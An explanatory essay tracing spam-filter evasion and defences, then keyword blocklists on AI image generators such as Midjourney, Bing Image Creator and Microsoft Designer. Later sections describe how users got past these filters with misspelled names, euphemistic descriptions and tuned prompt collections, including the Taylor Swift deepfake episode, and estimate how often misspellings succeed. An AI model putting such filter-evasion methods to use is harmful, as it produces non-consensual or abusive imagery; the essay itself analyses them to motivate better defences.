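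The defence against look-alike characters is normalisation, which replaces each one with a standard letter before the filter runs. This is much easier than guessing at a misspelling, because most replacements can be looked up in a fixed table. Sørensen and Larsen (2008) put a program of this kind, which also handled scrambled and misspelled words, in front of SpamAssassin. It raised the average score of deliberately disguised spam by 56%. The share of spam caught may have risen by a different amount, because at the default threshold of 5.0, a 56% increase changes the result only for messages that already scored at least 3.2.

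Look-alike characters remained a minor technique. Pardo and Johnston (2011), in *Spammers take advantage of Unicode normalisation to hide URLs*, reported a low but steady number of spam messages that used them in web links. Links are a special case in email because both a person and a browser have to read them, so the trick works only if the browser converts the odd characters back into a real address.

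### Synonyms and innocent words

In 2003 Graham thought spammers were likely to get past his filter only by rewriting their advertisements in less suspicious language. He doubted that many could do it. A mortgage advertisement would have to avoid "mortgage" (0.9995), "lenders" (0.9862) and "refinance" (0.9612), and the replacements would have to differ from everyone else's. Spammers' software could misspell words, but he wrote that rewriting the text "would take AI".

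Karlberger and colleagues automated a crude form of word substitution in 2007. Their program looked up each word's spam probability in a trained copy of SpamAssassin. If the probability was above 60%, it searched a thesaurus for a synonym with a lower probability. They removed every header except the subject line from 100 spam messages, then ran the messages through three filters before and after the substitutions.

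| Filter | Missed before | Missed with synonyms | Missed with synonyms and letter swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | 25 | 31 | 32 |
| DSPAM | 25 | 53 | 56 |
| Gmail | 15 | 23 | 23 |

DSPAM, which relied mainly on word probabilities, missed more than twice as much spam when words were replaced with synonyms. SpamAssassin also checked web links against lists of known spam sites, and a single link could be enough to block a message whatever its wording. The last column adds disguised spellings for some of the words that had no suitable synonym. These made almost no difference, so by 2007 replacing a word with a synonym worked much better than misspelling it.

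The program did not always produce good advertising. It replaced "go" with "locomote" and "weight loss" with "weight passing". It could not replace "Viagra", because a brand name has no synonym.

Other spammers left the suspicious words alone and added innocent ones. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) pointed out that companies selling word-probability filters tended to say this tactic failed, while their competitors said it worked. His own earlier test found that adding random words rarely worked, with only 0.04% of the altered messages getting through. Most dictionary words are rare in anyone's mail, so they provide little evidence that a message is legitimate. Graham's filter was also hard to dilute by design, because it scored only the fifteen words furthest from neutral.

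Common words worked better against some filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu made 1,000 versions of one short spam message, each with 100 common English words added. The filter SpamBayes classified 943 as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. A second filter, CRM114, caught them all. Graham-Cumming reports the criticism that the test messages had very little header information, which most such filters depend on.

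In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek measured the effect on a larger scale, with two filters trained on half a million messages from Hotmail users. Adding random dictionary words made spam look even more like spam to the filters. Adding words that were frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam was far more effective. With 112 such words, half of the blocked spam got past one filter, and 149 did the same for the other. A spammer who could send test messages and see which ones arrived needed only 29 words for the first filter and 9 for the second, but finding them took more than 60,000 tests. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on messages that included the padded spam, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack.

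Retraining can also do harm. If users keep marking padded spam as spam, the filter gradually starts to treat the harmless words in it as signs of spam. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common words to the spam used for training. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Padding could therefore cause filters to block legitimate mail even when it got no spam through. One of the researchers' countermeasures was to ignore common words.

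### How quickly the rules went out of date

Spammers gave up many of these techniques, and SpamAssassin's developers had to keep replacing its rules. In 2006 Calton Pu and Steve Webb studied this turnover by running SpamAssassin's tests, each of which checks for one technique, on 1.4 million spam messages from 2003 to 2006. They sorted the techniques into those that died out, those that persisted even though filters could detect them ("co-existence"), and those with a mixed or irregular history.

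Irwin and Friedman repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends* (2008), using 169,274 messages collected from South African mail servers between 2003 and 2007.

| Pattern | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Died out | 48% | 51% |
| Persisted | 13% | 31% |
| Mixed or irregular | 39% | 18% |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than it looks. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting, so Irwin and Friedman invented their own, which counts a technique as extinct even if it was absent all along. Irwin and Friedman also had less than a tenth as many messages per month as Pu and Webb, mostly from one personal mail server and a service for about 3,000 school users. Many of the tests concern headers and formatting, so the table can't show the rate at which misspellings died out.

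The two studies also used different versions of SpamAssassin. Irwin and Friedman counted 795 tests in the 3.1 series, which Pu and Webb had used, and 746 in the 3.2 series. Only 383 tests were in both, so more than half of the 3.1 tests were gone by 3.2. This turnover weakens the comparison between the studies, but it is good evidence of how much work a set of handwritten rules requires.

Guerra and colleagues got a similar result when they counted only rules that needed no outside information, such as lists of known spam servers. Between the releases of June 2005 and January 2007, the developers removed 231 of 500 rules and added 367. The researchers then ran six releases of the filter on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each release after the first did best on spam from the year before it came out. The January 2007 release was the best of the six for over 65% of the spam from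 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

Guerra and colleagues conclude that spammers drop a technique when they notice a filter catching it. That probably happened in some cases. Subject lines entirely in capitals, for instance, fell from 13% of spam to 1% after a rule against them appeared. But developers write rules for whatever is common at the time, and a technique at its peak tends to decline with or without a rule. The use of formatting code to hide words began to fall at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin's first rules against it appeared in the June 2004 release. That release can't have started the decline, though other filters may have caught the technique earlier.

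Some techniques became more common after the rules arrived. Illegal characters in the subject line, for example, went from 1% of spam to 5%. Every release, even the oldest, easily caught a large group of messages, and Guerra and colleagues suspect that these were the ones that used words like "Viagra" undisguised. This group still made up about a fifth of spam in 2010, which fits what Hayes had seen in his inbox. Spam came from many senders, some of whom kept using old software or old habits long after filters had caught up.

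Discarding old rules is therefore risky. In 2010 the share of spam that the 2007 release caught best was rising again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had returned to a technique from 2006 because the newer release no longer detected it well.

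## How email spam was contained: language, senders and payments

A filter can learn a misspelled word after seeing it a few times. Translation replaces every word in the message, and a picture of the message contains no text for a word filter to process. Spammers tried both translation and pictures in the 2000s. Email providers got better at analyzing messages, but they also checked who was sending them, and other people tried to cut off the money that spam earned.

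### Filters and foreign languages

A word-probability filter's handling of a foreign-language message depended on the mail it had been trained on. A filter trained only on English mail had no data on nearly all the words in its first German message. Graham's filter treated new words as almost neutral, so the headers and links largely decided the result.

A filter behaved very differently if its owner had received plenty of Korean or Japanese spam but no legitimate mail in those languages. In *Foreign language spam*, Peters (2002) described how the filter SpamBayes handled such mail in his own inbox. A bug had turned most of the Asian characters into question marks, and the filter had given a row of four question marks a spam probability of 0.9986. After another developer fixed the bug, the filter caught the spam using tokens that recorded how much of a string lay outside the basic English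 characters. Peters then proposed bringing the question marks back as an option, because they took up less space in the filter's database, but he warned that this suited only people whose legitimate mail was in plain English characters, or nearly so. With the question marks, the filter could hardly tell one Korean word from another, so a friend's first letter in Korean would have scored much like the spam.

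Spam filters had little trouble with a second language once they also received legitimate mail in that language. *TREC 2006 Spam Track Overview* (Cormack, 2006) compared the same filters on 37,822 English and 64,620 Chinese messages. Each filter classified the messages in date order and received the correct label after each one. The best filter overall had a 0.054% chance of giving a random spam message a lower spam score than a random legitimate one in English, and a 0.0035% chance in Chinese. Of the 30 filter versions that ran on both collections, 24 did better in Chinese, and the six exceptions all came from universities in Beijing and Harbin.

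But the Chinese messages were unusually easy to sort. The legitimate ones came from a mailing list and the spam came from a trap set up only to attract it, so the filters may partly have learned to tell those two sources apart.

### SpamAssassin's language settings

SpamAssassin has two settings for people who expect mail in only a few languages. One, ok_locales, uses the character set, a label in each email that specifies which alphabet to display. The user lists the acceptable groups (Western, Japanese, Korean, Cyrillic, Thai or Chinese), and messages in other groups get extra points toward the spam threshold. All groups are allowed by default, and the Apache SpamAssassin project suggests restricting them only for people who get a lot of foreign spam and never any legitimate mail in those languages. English, German and French are all in the Western group, so the setting does nothing about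 spam translated from English into German.

In *Please fix spamassassin's score configuration* (2002), a discussion on the Debian software project's mailing list, one participant recommended the English-only setting because it caught "a LOT of spam". Another objected that the project's server also ran Chinese and Japanese lists. Individual users could still choose the setting, but no single choice was right for every list on a shared server.

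Character-set labels were also a poor guide to a message's language. A SpamAssassin bug report that stayed open for years, *ok_locales not working on windows-\* charsets*, began with a complaint that Hebrew subject lines were getting through. The program exempted all Windows character sets because someone with a Hebrew copy of Windows might well write in English and send the message under the Hebrew label. One contributor wanted to reject such mail because email standards require the narrowest label that fits the text. A developer replied that SpamAssassin had to separate spam from legitimate mail, and that whether a sender followed the labelling rules may have nothing to do with that. Another contributor had tried a stricter rule on his own system in 2009 and found that it caught mail from customers who occasionally wrote in Greek.

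Allowing a language in SpamAssassin didn't always stop the filter from penalising mail in that language. In *MD 2.48 , SA 3.0001 CHARSET_FARAWAY_HEADERS*, premselaar (2004) reported that it still penalised Japanese subject lines after he had allowed Japanese. In *Can I lower SpamAssassin points for CHARSET_FARAWAY_HEADER ?*, Tiredhead (2007) had allowed Chinese, but mail from Chinese correspondents still got 3.2 points. That was not enough to block a message at the default threshold of 5.0, but Tiredhead had lowered the threshold to 2 to catch more spam, so the faulty rule alone blocked legitimate mail.

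The other setting, ok_languages, guesses the language from the text. The program counts short runs of letters, such as "th" or "sch", and compares up to 400 of them with a profile of each language. It keeps every language that scores within 2% of the best match. If more than three remain, it treats the language as unknown and adds no points. Otherwise, it adds points if none of the remaining languages is on the user's list. According to SpamAssassin's manual page for the feature, the program ignores most languages with fewer than about five million speakers unless the user lists them. Welsh is one of these, so the program would have had to match messages like the ones the UK Parliament reportedly blocked to another language or treat their language as unknown.

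In *ok_languages contribution*, Quinlan (2002) tested the rule on his own mail. The rule matched 87 spam messages and one legitimate message, and missed spam messages fell from 149 to 124, so the program was already catching 62 of the 87 for other reasons. Quinlan then exempted very short texts, which removed the one false block. This is a good result for someone who reads only English, but people who write in other languages bear almost all the risk of a false block.

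### Translated spam in 2009

Spam was still rarely translated when Kaspersky (2006) found only "sporadic" attempts to adapt English spam for Russian readers. In 2009, the email security company MessageLabs reported that spammers were using automatic translation on a large scale for the first time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Latest MessageLabs intelligence report* puts the share of spam in the local language at 53% in France, 46% in Germany and 25% in the Netherlands. Help Net Security's *Automated spam translation keeps global spam rates near 90%* reports that MessageLabs attributed a 13% increase in spam levels in those countries since May to translation.

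These figures show that spammers sent a lot of translated mail to a few countries, but they don't measure how much of it got past the filters. Worldwide, only one spam message in 20 was in a language other than English. InternetNews' *Spam Learns a New Language* reports that the share had risen from 1 or 2% to 6 or 7% in three or four years, so the report's 5% was slightly below a level that spam had already reached.

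Translation may not have helped spammers much, partly because filters could check more than the text. *Native Language Spam* (Werner, 2009) describes a fake PayPal warning from August 2009, written in very bad German. Its link was already on Google's list of dangerous addresses, so a filter that checked links could have caught the message without processing the German. There is little evidence that translation defeated email filters, and spammers had a simpler reason to translate, since more people in Germany will answer an advertisement in German. They also couldn't choose a language just because filters handled it badly, as the recipient had to be able to read it.

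### Text inside pictures, 2006–2007

Spammers could put the advertisement in a picture, which kept it in the recipient's language but hid the words from filters that read only text. Filters could recognize an exact copy of a known picture by its checksum, a short number computed from the file, but changing a few pixels changes the checksum. In the first half of 2006, Kaspersky saw spammers rotate each copy by a random angle, cut it into pieces that the recipient's email program reassembled, or draw every letter as a separate image.

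Many of these pictures promoted cheap shares. Spammers bought the shares, sent out the tip and sold when other people pushed up the price. Recipients bought through an ordinary broker, so the messages needed no link, and filters lost a second thing to check. Anderson, Fleizach and colleagues, in *Spamscatter*, cite an industry estimate that the share of spam with a web link fell from 85% in 2005 to 55% in 2006 as picture-based stock spam grew.

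Symantec's *The State of Spam* (2007) estimates that picture spam made up nearly 52% of all spam at its peak in January 2007. This fell to 37% in March, 27% in April and 16% in May. Spam still made up around 65% of email in May, so spammers had evidently changed the form of their messages without sending fewer. Some now linked to pictures stored on the web, which again gave filters an address to check. Others put the text in PDF attachments. eWeek's *Spam and the Housing Bust* reports that PDF spam reached nearly 20% of all spam that summer and had fallen below 1% by the end of August.

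Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, analysed 5.5 million spam messages that one person's trap addresses collected between 1998 and 2013. Picture attachments never exceeded 5% of them, and the gap from Symantec's 52% is far too big to be chance. Perhaps the senders of picture spam used address lists that didn't include the traps.

Filters could read the pictures with optical character recognition, software that converts images of text into text, but this took a lot of computing power. According to Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition*, many administrators instead limited their users' ability to receive messages with pictures, which blocked family photographs as well as spam. In May 2007 Marshal, a security company that sold email filters, named better image filtering as a possible reason for the decline in image spam, according to techpartner.news' *The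 end of image spam* (2007).

The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, tried to make stock spam unprofitable. On 8 March 2007 the SEC (2007) suspended trading in 35 companies that spammers had repeatedly promoted. In October it cited a private security report that attributed a 30% fall in stock spam to the SEC's actions. A spokesman for the email security company Postini doubted this in Kiplinger's *Stock-Scam Crackdown*, pointing to a huge spam campaign in August for Prime Time Group. Prime Time's shares rose 25% in a day, to 11 cents, and were worth 2 cents two months later. The suspensions also can't explain the whole decline in picture spam, which began to fall from its January peak before regulators had much time to affect it.

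### Who is sending

Spammers can change the text of a message with almost no effort, but changing where it comes from is harder because the receiving server can identify the internet address of the machine that delivers it. An address that suddenly sends 50,000 messages in an hour is suspicious whatever the messages contain.

By 2006 internet providers were limiting how many messages a customer could send and forcing outgoing mail through servers they could monitor. Spammers responded with botnets, networks of other people's computers that they had infected and controlled remotely, so that they could send less from each machine. Google's *1 billion messages not served* (2007), using figures from Postini, dates the surge in botnet spam to September 2006 and reports that volumes had since risen by more than 163%.

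Sender reputation is a record of how recipients treated earlier mail from the same source. If users marked 900 of the last 1,000 messages from a domain (the part of an email address after the @) as spam, the next one is probably spam too, even if its wording is new. But anyone can type someone else's domain into the sender line, so a provider must first check that the message really came from that domain. Taylor's *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (2006) describes how Gmail calculated reputations only for domains whose identity it could check.

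Three standards now do most of this checking:

1. With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the delivering machine is on the list. Forwarded mail can fail this check, because it arrives from the forwarder's machine.
2. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server adds a digital signature that it computes from the message with a secret key. The receiving server checks the signature with a public key from the domain's records. A valid signature shows that the signed parts have not changed on the way.
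3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires the domain that the reader sees to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Authentication doesn't show that a message is wanted. A spammer can buy a domain, publish the right records and pass every check, at least until the domain earns a bad reputation. A small business's new domain has no reputation either, so it is hard to tell from a spammer's new domain.

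Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* says that Gmail users then received 75% fewer unauthenticated messages. In February 2024 the company added stricter rules for senders of 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, who must also make unsubscribing easy. tech360.tv reports 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Some of that drop was surely spam that stopped arriving, but legitimate companies that published their missing authentication records would also have lowered the count. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail has been tightening enforcement since November 2025 and now rejects some messages that break the rules.

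### What spam earned

Anderson and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that a spam campaign might use thousands of machines to send messages and a single server to take orders. They followed the links in about a million messages a week and found some 2,000 scams, only 6% of which used more than one physical server. More than half of the mailings lasted less than 12 hours, but half of the scams stayed online for at least a week. One software scam used 85 machines in more than 30 countries to send its spam, but only three servers, in China and Russia, to host the scam.

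In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured how many people who were sent spam bought anything. Their machines joined the Storm botnet and relayed its operators' instructions to infected computers. The researchers changed the links in some of the spam to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded anyone who tried to pay, then showed an error message without taking card details.

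| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | about 347.6 million | |
| Accepted by a mail server | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 376 |

That is one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The 28 orders, over 26 days, would have brought in about $2,730, or just under $8 per million messages. Sending spam then cost about $80 per million messages, so a pharmacy that hired someone else's botnet at that price would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues thought that Storm's operators were probably advertising for themselves. The researchers controlled only about 1.5% of the botnet and estimated that all of it could earn about $7,000 a day from the pharmacy. A few sales more or fewer would have changed that estimate considerably.

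The effect of a filter on this business is easy to calculate. If *b* is the chance that someone who receives the message buys and *m* is the income from a sale, then with a catch rate of *r* a million messages earn

1,000,000 × (1 − *r*) × *b* × *m*

Raising *r* from 50% to 50.5% costs the spammer only 1% of this income, but raising it from 99% to 99.5% costs half, because half as many messages arrive. The spammer can make up the loss by sending twice as many, which is one reason volumes grew as filters improved. Disguising the words may help more messages arrive, but it also lowers *b*. SC Media's *Battle of wills* observed that the disguised messages that still got through tended to be almost unreadable.

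*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and visited the sites. They placed more than 100 orders for medicines, copies of luxury goods and software, and used the card transactions to identify the bank that took each payment for the seller. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in that spam.

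A spammer can replace a blocked domain within hours for a few dollars. A new account for taking card payments costs more and takes longer to get, and few banks were willing to provide one. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) describes what happened when brand owners bought counterfeits of their products from spammers and complained to the card networks. Banks closed many of the accounts, and some sellers gave up. This approach doesn't affect phishing, because the sender steals passwords and doesn't need to take card payments.

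### Misspellings and hidden text since 2023

Gmail later addressed misspellings again with RETVec, a small text model that Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues at Google described in 2023. Many classifiers look up each word, or piece of a word, in a fixed vocabulary, and a misspelling may be missing from it or break into unfamiliar pieces. RETVec instead encodes up to 16 characters of each word, writing each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits. A small neural network then turns the resulting 384 digits into 256 numbers, which the spam classifier receives in place of the word.

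During training, the network saw many altered versions of the same word, with letters missing, added or replaced by look-alikes, and learned to give them similar numbers. "V1agra" should therefore get numbers close to those for "Viagra" even if nobody has used that spelling before. RETVec is much faster than Lee and Ng's program because it doesn't have to search a dictionary for the intended word. It also covers more than 100 languages.

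Google reported that replacing the previous text component of Gmail's spam classifier with RETVec raised the catch rate by 38% and cut the false-block rate by 19.4%. Changing the threshold could not have done both, so the classifier itself improved. But the 38% can't apply to Gmail's filtering as a whole. Google has long said that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, whereas if the 38% is a relative increase, the old classifier must have caught less than about 72% of the spam in the test, because a 38% increase on any higher rate would exceed 100%. The comparison was probably between single classifiers, perhaps on messages that other checks had not already stopped. Google did not publish the underlying rates.

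Other tricks leave the spelling intact on the screen. SC Media described early spammers who put invisible formatting tags inside words, or added irrelevant text in tiny type to confuse statistical filters. Both tricks are still in use. Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported in January 2025 that it had seen more hidden text in email during the second half of 2024. Some senders put characters with no width between the letters of a brand name. In one case, an English message contained hidden French sentences, and Microsoft's filter labelled it as French.

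A filter can counter these tricks by checking only the text the recipient will see, but it first has to work out which text that is, and email formatting can hide text in many ways. Treating all hidden text as a sign of spam would block legitimate email, because ordinary newsletters use hidden text to control the preview line in the inbox.

### How much each measure can claim

Spam's share of email has fallen substantially. Kaspersky put it at 75–78% in the spring of 2006, or more than three spam messages for each legitimate one. By 2025, the company's figure was about 0.8 spam messages for each legitimate one. Growth in legitimate mail may explain part of the decline. In the archive that Wang and colleagues studied, the number of spam messages generally rose through 2013, even though spam's share of email had reached a five-year low in 2012.

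Filters are the main reason people see little spam in their inboxes, since nearly half of all email is still spam. It is harder to tell how much reading the words contributes and how much checking the source does, because modern products do both. The synonym test by Karlberger and colleagues gives some idea, since swapping in synonyms weakened the word-based DSPAM far more than SpamAssassin, which also checked links. The test probably understates how much evidence other than the words helps, because most of the headers had been removed.

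Shutting down botnets had the most visible effect on spam volume, but the effect didn't last. On 11 November 2008, McColo, a Californian hosting company whose servers controlled six large botnets, lost its connection to the internet, and spam fell sharply. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (2009) raised the question of whether only the easily blocked spam had disappeared. If so, recipients would have noticed little difference, although their providers had less mail to process.

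The payment measures probably hurt the sale of pills and copied watches, since they cut off the income directly. Their share of the overall decline in spam is uncertain because other botnets closed in the same years. RETVec and Gmail's compulsory authentication came a decade or more after the low of 2012, so neither can have caused the earlier fall. Language settings were only an option for people who expected no foreign mail.

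## Image generators bring back the word list, 2022–2026

Image generators reached the general public in 2022, long after email providers had stopped relying on word lists. The companies that ran the generators used word lists anyway, probably because they could write a list quickly and add a word within minutes of a bad news story.

### Midjourney's banned anatomy

In February 2023 Midjourney, one of the most popular image generators, was refusing prompts that contained "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and several other words for the reproductive system. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the ban as a temporary measure against shocking or gory pictures. Midjourney also locked some people out for a while after they tried one of the words.

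The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) describes some of the people whose prompts the list blocked. Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, wanted a picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ, but Midjourney blocked the word. It also blocked "abortion", "condom" and "speculum", while allowing "liver", "kidney" and "stethoscope". Whole-word matching would not have helped, just as it would not have helped with the UK Parliament's sexual offences bill, because the blocked terms are whole words with their ordinary meanings.

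The list also missed some alternative spellings. After Midjourney refused one of her medical requests, Rockwell changed a word from its American to its British spelling, and the generator produced pictures with nudity and injuries. The list included only the American spelling, but the image model had learned both.

Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies blocked words because it was the cheapest and quickest option, and that blocking them produced "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives". David Holz, Midjourney's founder, said he was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and would not rely on banned words.

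### Caesar, Disney and the Bing list

Microsoft's free Bing Image Creator had similar trouble that autumn. In September 2023, *Et Tu, Bing?*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, reported that the generator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including "Julius Caesar petting a cat". "Caesar" alone worked and produced moody pictures of a Roman leader, so blocking the full name did not stop users from generating images of him.

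Bing allowed Caligula, Nero, Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler, but it blocked Hitler, Stalin, Donald Trump and Joe Biden. It seems to have used a list of full names, though Microsoft did not explain how it chose them. A spokesperson said only that the company was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that could be harmful even if people did not see them that way. Midjourney also began blocking pictures of Trump and Biden, according to Nover in *Midjourney quiets down politics*.

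The investigative journalism group Bellingcat tested the same generator in October 2023, after users of the forum 4chan had made antisemitic propaganda with it. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* describes two filters. The first showed a content warning immediately, and the group's experiments suggested that it used a fixed list of keywords. The second stopped some of the remaining prompts after Bing had begun to make the picture, and showed a different message.

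The keyword stage consistently refused "Nazi" and the names of the best-known concentration camps, but often accepted the names of particular military units and less famous camps. A historian would consider these names at least as strong a sign of the subject as the word "Nazi". The image model had learned what they referred to, but the list contained only the names its writers had thought of.

In November, Bing's image generator briefly refused prompts containing the word "Disney", after people had used it to make fake film posters with the company's logo. During the ban, a 404 Media reporter described the studio without naming it and got a slightly blurry version of the logo. A few minutes later, Bing accepted the name again and produced perfect logos. This contradicted a Financial Times report that Microsoft now allowed the word but had stopped the tool from drawing the logo accurately.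 Bing's rules changed several times while the 404 Media reporter was writing the article.

### The Taylor Swift images

In late January 2024, sexual AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. 404 Media traced them to 4chan and to a Telegram group where people were using Microsoft's image tool Designer. According to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*, the analysis company Graphika found that 4chan users had been holding daily contests for weeks to find wording that got past the filters of popular image services.

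Users had two methods, according to 404 Media, which VentureBeat quotes. They slightly misspelled celebrities' names, and they described sexual pictures without using sexual terms. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* describes 404 Media's own test, in which Designer refused an actress's name as normally written but accepted a slightly altered form.

Microsoft disputed part of this but still strengthened its text filtering. In a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*, the company said that it had been unable to reproduce the images, that its explicit-content filters had been running, and that it had "found no evidence that they were bypassed so far".

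The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. 404 Media showed that the group recommended Designer and that the methods worked there, but that does not prove where any particular picture came from. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes 404 Media's original report, which says only that a free Microsoft tool was at least one of those the group used. Microsoft's statement is also weak evidence. When a working filter misses a misspelled name, the company's records show an accepted prompt, just as they do for a harmless request. To find the misses, someone would have to go through the accepted prompts or the finished pictures, and Microsoft did not say whether anyone had.

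404 Media's *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* reports that Microsoft then added protections to Designer, and the methods 404 Media had described stopped working. Users on 4chan said they had already found other methods.

### One misspelling out of 337

Microsoft extended its blocks again in March 2024. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reported on 6 March that Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had written to US regulators and the company's board to warn that the Copilot image generator made harmful pictures too easily. Two days later the generator was refusing "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis), according to a CNBC report summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator after employee goes to FTC* (2024). Users also saw a warning that they could lose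 access after repeated violations. The generator still produced images of violent car crashes, and Stuff (2024) complained that questionable pictures were still possible more generally.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* lists a misspelling, "pro choce", among the blocked phrases. If somebody added it by hand, it is the same kind of entry as SpamAssassin's rule for "Vagira" and "Viaggra". "Choce" is one of 337 ways to misspell "choice" with a single mistake: 6 leave out a letter, 5 swap two neighbouring letters, 150 replace a letter and 176 add one.

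A program could instead match any word within one mistake of a listed word. But a list with the entry "nude" would then also match "rude", "node" and "nudge", which is the Scunthorpe problem again. The rule would still miss the many readable misspellings that contain two mistakes, such as "elefant", which leaves out the "p" of "elephant" and replaces the "h".

### How a generator reads "elefant"

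Suppose a platform has put "elephant" on its list, and a user asks for a grey elefant raising its trunk beside a river. The misspelling doesn't match the list, so the prompt goes to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly joining the pair that occurs most often in a large body of text. A frequent word like "elephant" usually ends up as one token, while a rarer string like "elefant" stays in pieces, perhaps "ele" and "fant", though encoders differ in where they split it.

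Each token has its own list of numbers, which the encoder learned in training. At this point the numbers for the two pieces need not resemble those for "elephant." The encoder then passes the numbers through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's numbers.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, traced how language models put a word back together after it has been split into tokens. In the first layers, the last token collects information from the earlier ones. The model then adds numbers, stored in its weights, that represent the whole word. To measure this, they took words that normally form a single token and split them into several. At each layer they checked whether the numbers for the last token were closer to the original word than to anything else in the vocabulary. In Llama 2,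 this was true of more than 80% of the words at the best layer.

They repeated the test with typing errors, swapping two neighbouring letters, dropping a letter or adding one at random. The best layer now recovered about 40% of the words, and 66% were recovered in at least one layer. Each word had the 100 preceding tokens of the original text as context. Removing this context lowered the rates only slightly in these experiments, so the model relied mostly on the letters of the word.

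Llama 2 generates only text, but many newer image generators use a language model as their text encoder. Older ones mostly use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP learned to represent each caption as numbers close to those for its own picture and far from those for other pictures. Web captions contain many typing errors, and "elefant" is also the Swedish word for elephant. If enough photographs of elephants have that word in their captions, CLIP learns the connection directly, without inferring the intended word. The rest of the prompt also helps, because a grey animal raising its trunk beside a river is probably an elephant.

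This doesn't always work. *Curriculum-DPO++* (2026), a study of a training method for image generators, lists misspelled prompts among the failures of the models it tested. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) discusses earlier findings that a small change to a prompt can greatly change what Stable Diffusion draws, and attributes this to the text encoder. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) tests typing errors, reordered words and synonyms, any of which may change the pictures that CLIP ranks highest for a query. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) uses captions altered to mislead CLIP, such as one about a "griezly bear", and argues for a more robust encoder. Such an encoder would give better pictures to people who can't spell, but it would also correctly interpret more prompts disguised to get past a filter.

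A user sees the result of a misspelled prompt within seconds or minutes, so finding a misspelling that gets past the filter and that the encoder still interprets correctly is much easier than testing disguises was in email. Suppose an encoder correctly interprets 40% of a user's misspellings, and the list misses them all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. Without an output check, the only obstacle is that the platform may notice the refused attempts and suspend the account.

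### Checking what the encoder understood

An email filter such as Lee and Ng's program could only estimate how a human reader would interpret a disguised word. An image platform that runs its own generator can examine the numbers its encoder produces from the prompt before the generator uses them. If the numbers for "elefant" are close to those for "elephant", the platform can check for that similarity. If they aren't, the generator probably won't draw an elephant, so missing the word does no harm.

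*InGuard* (2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, has some evidence for this second possibility. The researchers gave several older collections of prompts to five recent generators and counted the pornographic pictures. A program had tuned the prompts in one collection, MMA-Diffusion, against earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, and only 1% to 26% of them produced a pornographic picture on the newer generators. Prompts in ordinary language, which the researchers had derived from real images, did so 31% to 77% of the time. A disguise that works on one encoder can evidently lose its meaning in another. But prompts from a second tuned collection, Ring-A-Bell, still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, so some disguises carry over.

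The simplest way to use the encoder is to compare its output for the prompt with its output for a forbidden concept. A common measure is the cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers *a* and *b*, it is

(*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the length of *a*. Real encoders use hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the idea. If "elephant" is (4, 3) and "elefant" is (3, 4), both have length 5, and the similarity is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96. If "teapot" is (−3, 4), its similarity to "elephant" is 0. A filter that blocks everything above 0.9 would catch the misspelling without having it on a list.

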